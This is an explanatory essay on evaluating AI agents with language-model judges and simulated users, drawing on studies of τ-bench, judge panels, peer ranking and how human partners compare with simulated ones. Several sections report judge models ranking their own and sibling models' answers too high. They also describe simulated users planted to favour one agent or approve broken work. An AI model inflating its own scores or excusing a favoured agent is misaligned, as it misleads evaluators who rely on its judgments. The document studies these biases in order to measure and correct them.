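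Hiding names is still worthwhile, especially when a judge would otherwise see its own earlier draft labelled as its own. But the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers at least as strongly with the names hidden. Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference in material without style, which suggests that wording, format and habits of argument cause most of it, though this is only a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would have an outside model rewrite the medical answers in one uniform style and ask the same judges to rank them again. For now, an evaluator should assume that judges can tell who wrote what in a long transcript, as the voters in Agent Island may have done.

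### Panels and excluded votes

A panel of judges reduces the effect of self-preference without removing it. If one judge in eight places its own answer three places too high, the answer's average place still improves by three eighths of a place. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, but still biased. Adding accurate judges helped more than adding judges from new model families. A panel can't average out an error that all its members share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average across the judges.

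Longer answers may also be more complete, so that last figure doesn't prove length bias. Ng and colleagues found the opposite association, with scores about 0.2 points lower for each doubling of the number of words an agent wrote. But they counted words over the whole dialogue, and an agent writes more when a complaint drags on unresolved. To isolate length bias, an evaluator would have to pad an answer with empty sentences and have it judged again.

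Excluding each judge's vote on its own work is a stronger correction than dilution. In the medical study, it would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and only 0.02 places ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a judge that ranks itself higher also moves its rivals down, and deleting only its own place doesn't correct theirs. Having each judge rank only the other models' answers avoids this problem.

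Sibling models pose a further problem. Ansari and colleagues report that the two judges of a family together placed the family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes the exact author, so it doesn't show whether the sibling has a preference of its own. Their two averages together do suggest an answer. Let e be the advantage that an answer gets from its own model and s the advantage from the sibling, both relative to the six judges from other families. If both published averages weight all answers equally, then

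e − s/7 = 1.22 and (e + s)/2 = 1.27

which gives about 1.4 for e and 1.2 for s. The sibling was nearly as partial as the author, so evaluators should exclude the whole family, at least when its models are as closely related as these.

### Peer ranking

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let all the competing models judge and relied on the vote-counting method to limit self-preference. Six models answered each question, and each ranked all six answers. The Kemeny-Young method then combined the six rankings into the order that contradicts the fewest of their pairwise preferences.

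A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each model puts itself first but ranks the other two correctly. The three rankings are A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer A to C, and two prefer B to C, so the majority vote recovers the true order. If C's developer adds two sibling judges that vote as C does, C wins by three votes to two against each rival.

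By the same reasoning as for the medical rankings, the models placed their own answers to a set of general questions about 0.36 places too high on average. Leaving out these self-votes changed a model's average place by at most 0.31 on the three question sets that Gao and colleagues report in most detail. They also compared the combined ranking for each question with that of Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. The correlation averaged 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. Over whole question sets, the correlations were much higher, from 0.71 to 0.94, though on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, ranking the models by accuracy matched Chatbot Arena slightly better than the combined ranking did (0.93 against 0.92).

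This is moderate support for peer ranking. The six models dated from 2024. Three came from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, so neither family could outvote the other, but real pools are rarely so balanced. Chatbot Arena supplied one fixed ranking for each type of task rather than people's opinions of the particular answers, so even a perfect judge would not have matched it on every question.

### Rubrics, human raters and rules

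How much a rubric reduces self-preference depends on how it divides up the judgment. Pombal and colleagues found clearly less self-preference when judges checked answers against criteria than when they chose between two answers. In the medical study, a rubric with five broad headings, such as accuracy and completeness, barely lowered self-preference, from 1.26 places to 1.22. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare two answers one quality at a time instead of as a whole, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

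The 31.5% figure also depends on an imprecise measure of answer quality. Yang and colleagues tested judges on pairs of equally good answers, counting two answers as equally good if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. But the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. In a set of deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. The method can find large biases with few resources, but it can't determine whether small ones are real.

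Human ratings are the obvious outside measure for dialogue, provided that the evaluator compares them with the judge's scores separately for each model. In the complaint study, three people scored 200 dialogues. GPT-5's scores correlated with their combined scores at 0.79 to 0.83, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can tell good complaint handling from bad, but it provides little evidence about self-preference, because a judge can agree with people about most dialogues and still slightly inflate the scores of its own.

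The sample was also too small to test for self-preference. If the 200 dialogues were spread evenly over the seven agents, each agent had about 29. With a correlation of 0.8, the test could then reliably detect only a self-preference of at least about a third of a standard deviation, which is more than any judge showed. An evaluator with a limited budget for human raters should therefore spend most of it on dialogues by the judge's own model family and its closest rivals.

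If code can check a result, it is safest not to use a judge for it. In code review, a judge can comment on the reviewer's tone while tests determine whether the program works. In negotiations, a program can count the money. The M3-Bench arrangement extends this idea to conduct. The judge labels a message as a promise, and a rule can then compare the promise with the player's next move. The judge can still mislabel the message, but anyone can check and dispute a label much more easily than a trustworthiness score of 7 out of 10. At a minimum, a study has to name its judge. Li and colleagues did not, so readers can't check whether one of the four competitors also judged its own output.

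### When the judge asks the questions

A judge can also take part in the exchange. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) had one model interview six others on reasoning, factual knowledge and following instructions. The interviewer first rewrites a benchmark question to make memorised answers less useful, then comments on the reply and asks follow-up questions. According to the 2024 preprint, an evaluator can switch each of these functions on or off separately. Unlike a score for a single reply, the interview shows whether a model can use a correction or explain its answer. Kim and colleagues also report that the design reduces length bias and differences between runs.

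But the score now depends on the interviewer both as a judge, which may mark a reply too kindly, and as a participant, which helps determine what there is to mark. One model may get a comment that gives away the solution, while another gets a vague request to try again. An interviewer may also choose follow-ups on subjects it knows well, which its siblings probably know well too. In the two-line model, q then depends on what the interviewer asked as well as on the answer. A panel can correct marking errors by marking the recorded interviews again, but it can't recover answers to questions the interviewer didn't ask.

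The complaint study suggests how much the second kind of dependence can matter. When Ng and colleagues changed the judge, only two neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking. When they kept GPT-5 as the judge but had DeepSeek-V4-Pro play the customer instead of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from fifth to third and Qwen3-32B fell from third to fifth. Evaluators who use interviews should therefore have several interviewers question every model and estimate each interviewer's effect, as they would for reviewers in a code-review experiment. Asking every model the same few opening questions would also provide a comparison that no interviewer has influenced.

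## Comparisons with human partners

Ng and colleagues' ranking depended on which of two language models played the customer. The study had no human customers, so it can't show which ranking they would have produced. Finding out requires running the same tasks with both models and people as partners, which several groups did in 2025 and 2026.

Evaluators use simulated users mainly because people are expensive. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conversation with a person cost $5.33 in maths tutoring and $6.50 in document writing, compared with about $0.10 with a simulated user. People also differ a lot. When two people used the same assistant for the same writing topic, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases. A simulated user can repeat the same task with every agent under nearly the same conditions.

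### How τ-bench works

Most of the comparisons use τ-bench, a customer-service test that appeared in 2024. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe its scoring in detail. An episode runs as follows:

1. The simulated user gets a private instruction, such as to return an air purifier and have the refund paid through PayPal.
2. The agent gets a written policy and tools that look up and change the records of a shop or an airline. It doesn't see the user's instruction, so it has to learn from the conversation what the customer wants.
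3. They exchange messages until the user ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any facts that the task required. The agent passes only if both are right.

The test has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. As in Taboo, the result depends on both partners. If the user forgets to mention half of the request, the database ends up in the wrong state and the agent fails the task.

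### The same 165 tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers, with three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. The table compares people with GPT-4o as the user:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
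|---|---|---|
| have at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts come from word lists and patterns, so they are approximate, but the transcripts show the same contrast. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return the air purifier. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and finished in three turns. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, a participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested an alternative. Simulators also tended to give more details early on.

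The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The 95% margin of error on the human figure is about four points, so chance can't explain the largest gap. However, that gap comes from the most favourable of many simulators and isn't typical.

Simulated users also generally rated agents more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 and the participants filled in the same survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 steps higher on a three-step scale of how human it seemed, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

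The participants often disagreed with the program too. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. Some of them may have been mistaken, because a customer who reads that a refund has gone through has little reason to doubt it. But the program can also be wrong, because it fails an agent that solves the problem in an acceptable way the test's designers did not foresee.

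### What raises the success rate

Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information, staying cooperative and rarely showing frustration. Their main experiment did not vary these behaviours one at a time, so it can't show how many points each adds to the score.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran seven simulators on 375 tasks from a newer version of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and recorded which instructions each simulated user broke. When a user gave information before the agent asked for it, the agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average, though the direction varied across simulators and domains. When the user strayed from its goal, success was 51.5 points lower. These are associations, and a confusing task could cause both the user's mistake and the agent's failure. Still, they give little support to the idea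 that early information raises the score, at least for a strong agent. In successful episodes, the agent did less work when the user disclosed information early, making 1.06 fewer tool calls and asking 0.26 fewer questions.

Human mistakes may matter more. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who had caused each failure:

| Cause of the failure | With people | With simulated users |
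|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Agents may therefore do worse with people partly because people follow the written instructions less closely. Real customers will also leave things out, but they know what they want, whereas the participants in both studies were acting from a description. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a judge model to filter out careless role-play, so such mistakes should affect their 63.6% figure less.

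No study here separately measures the effect of politeness or pushback. Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the agent's success rates matched those with human users less closely. Because the prompt changed all these behaviors at once, we can't tell which change made the match worse. A more useful experiment would add one instruction at a time.

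### Difficulty, dialect and country

Changing only the user simulator can shift an agent's score as much as upgrading the agent might. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and they chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from no successes to five. Simulated success on these 18 tasks therefore averages 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the averages were this close only because larger errors cancelled out. On the tasks that the agent had never passed with a simulated user, it passed 30.8% of the time with people. On those it had passed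 three times out of five, it passed only 39.0% of the time with people. The gap between simulated users and people averaged 15.1 points per difficulty level, a measure the researchers call the calibration error.

The selection of tasks probably explains part of the gap on the hardest ones. A task that the agent passes 30% of the time still has a one-in-six chance of failing five runs in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so some tasks may be in the lowest group by chance. Fresh simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the gap remains. The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way. With a simulated user, the agent passed about 68% of all retail tasks, so new runs of the 60% group should move up towards that average, away from the human result. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change a level's success rate substantially.

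The match also varied between groups of speakers. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with African American English speakers. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American English speakers were Black, so other differences between the groups could contribute to the gap. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

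The calibration errors are less certain than the success rates. Each group in the table had about 40 people, which gives roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few conversations, even a perfect simulator would show an error of about five points by chance. The evidence that simulated users match some groups less well is therefore fairly good for the two American dialects, but weaker for how the countries rank.

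### Whether a simulator follows its instructions

A simulated user can also play its role badly, for instance by inventing an order number or giving up early. To measure this directly, Jain and Sandhu had a language model turn each task's private instruction into pass-or-fail criteria, 5.7 on average, and later check every conversation against them. A simulator's fidelity is the share of episodes in which it meets all the criteria. This is a strict standard, since a simulator that meets each criterion 97% of the time would meet all of them in only about 84% of episodes.

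| Simulated user | Agent's success | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent's score varied by 15.2 points depending on who played the user, and its success was weak evidence that the user was reliable. When Qwen played the user, it broke an instruction in almost 40% of episodes, yet the agent did nearly as well with it as with the most faithful simulator. Overall, the user broke an instruction in 24.4% of the episodes that the agent passed.

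Fidelity in this sense differs from realism. The most common violation was giving information too early, which a real customer would also do by opening with a name and an order number. The scores may also be too high. In the telecom tasks, users have their own tools, so code can check what they did. This check found 54 episodes in which the user had skipped a required action, and the judge model had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

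### A simulator that favours one agent

A simulated user, like a judge model, distorts a ranking if it favours one agent, and standard checks can miss this. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such checks using records of real people building apps, games and documents with an agent. They had a model replay each person's part with one of ten planted faults, and checked whether existing measures of simulator quality fell. The faults included pursuing a different goal, stopping early, approving broken work, and favouring one agent by excusing its errors and praising it more warmly.

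Measures adapted from two earlier evaluation suites, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each detected six of the ten faults, and those adapted from a third, VISTA, detected five. None of the three sets detected the favouritism. In almost every comparison, the VISTA measures scored users who approved broken work higher than the unaltered users.

Most of these measures assess one conversation at a time, checking whether the simulated user sounds human or keeps to the profile. A simulated user that favours one agent can pass, because a friendly, relevant reply doesn't show that it would have complained about the same work from another agent. In their new suite, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking from real users. Favouritism lowered the agreement by 0.04 on the Kendall scale, which their test counted as a detection. SimulatorArena's ratings showed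 a drop of 0.03, but the interval included zero, so the suites' results on this fault were closer than the labels "detected" and "missed" suggest. The new suite detected all ten faults, but its designers built it with these faults in mind. When only a tenth of the favoured agent's replays were biased, it distinguished biased sets from clean ones little better than chance.

Simulated users can fail to distinguish better results from worse ones even when no fault has been planted. In one unaltered replay, the user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, and another delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

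Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators' rankings of nine agents with rankings based on real users' satisfaction. The best simulator reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as users did and reversing six. The simulator whose overall behaviour most resembled people's reached 0.44, reversing ten pairs. An evaluator therefore has to check both whether a simulator behaves like people and whether it ranks agents correctly. A direct test for favouritism would show the simulator identical work from different agents, including one from its own model family, because self-preference might affect its feedback.

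### When a ranking survives

Replacing model partners with people can change how agents rank if people make the task much harder for some agents than for others. Two examples with invented numbers show a similar effect on all agents and an uneven one.

Suppose agent A succeeds in 78% of conversations with simulated users and agent B in 70%. Simulated users always state the whole request, but people leave out something essential in 18% of conversations, and both agents fail in those cases. With people, A therefore succeeds 64% of the time (0.82 × 78%) and B 57%. The scores with simulated users were far too high for both agents, but A is still better.

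Now suppose that C is good at asking for missing details, while D rarely asks but works very accurately once it has them:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the user gives all details at once | 75% | 85% |
| Success when the user leaves some out | 65% | 35% |
| With simulated users, 90% of whom give all details | 74% | 80% |
| With people, 40% of whom do | 69% | 55% |

D wins by six points in simulation but loses by 14 with people. It falls behind when fewer than 75% of users give all the details at once. An evaluator who knows how often real users do this can spot the risk of a reversed ranking before paying for a large human study.

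Real studies have produced both outcomes. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four versions of an assistant, which differed in whether and how the developers had adapted them to users' preferences. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's profile, and ranked the four versions in the same order as the participants did overall. But it predicted individuals poorly, picking a participant's favourite in 32.3% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

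GPT-4o ranked the first of the four conversations best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%, whereas people only slightly preferred the last. The ranking held despite this bias partly because the researchers shuffled the order of the conversations, which spread the bias evenly over the four versions. With a fixed order, the bias would probably have determined which version ranked first.

Simulated conversations can produce a correct ranking and still differ from human ones. In human conversations, the assistant tended to become more flattering after the user flattered it, but in simulated ones it became less flattering. A study of how flattery builds up would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion with these simulated users.

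Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a small assistant in conversations with a model prompted to act as a user. After training, the assistant scored higher with that simulated user. In a study with 283 people, however, it won only 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons with the untrained assistant. It had adapted to its training partner, which is the risk that Xuan and colleagues had warned of.

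### The case for simulated users

Better simulators can narrow the gap. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant with a user model trained on real people's messages to chatbots. Human judges preferred that assistant to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons. Using a larger prompted simulator did not clearly improve the assistant, but using a larger user model trained on human messages did, at least on an automatic benchmark. Assistants trained with prompted simulators also did much worse when tested with the user model trained on human messages. Switching to an unfamiliar simulator is therefore an easy way to check for problems before a human study.

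Purpose-built user models do better on some tasks than others. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) introduced one such model, UserLM-8b, and found that it gave a more realistic estimate of an assistant's performance in coding and maths conversations than prompted models did. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that on τ-bench it behaved less like people than most prompted models did. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, a lapse similar to the role drift in negotiations. One likely reason is that imitating ordinary chat users doesn't teach a small model to follow a detailed private instruction.

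Detailed profiles can help prompted simulators. Dou and colleagues compared simulated ratings with human ones over groups of conversations. Adding a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences or habits raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. But they extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then imitated, so it may have contained hints about how that conversation went. Profiles from a person's earlier conversations would be a fairer test.

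For some products, another model is the right partner. If a company's purchasing agent will negotiate with suppliers' agents, a test with human sellers would be less realistic than one with models. The evaluator then needs the kinds of agents the product will meet, including badly designed ones, and has no reason to make them imitate people.

For claims about human users, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. The human study can still be large. If two agents succeed about 65% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference between them requires roughly 560 conversations per agent. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, that would cost $3,000 to $3,600 per agent, which is feasible for two finalists but expensive for thirty agents.
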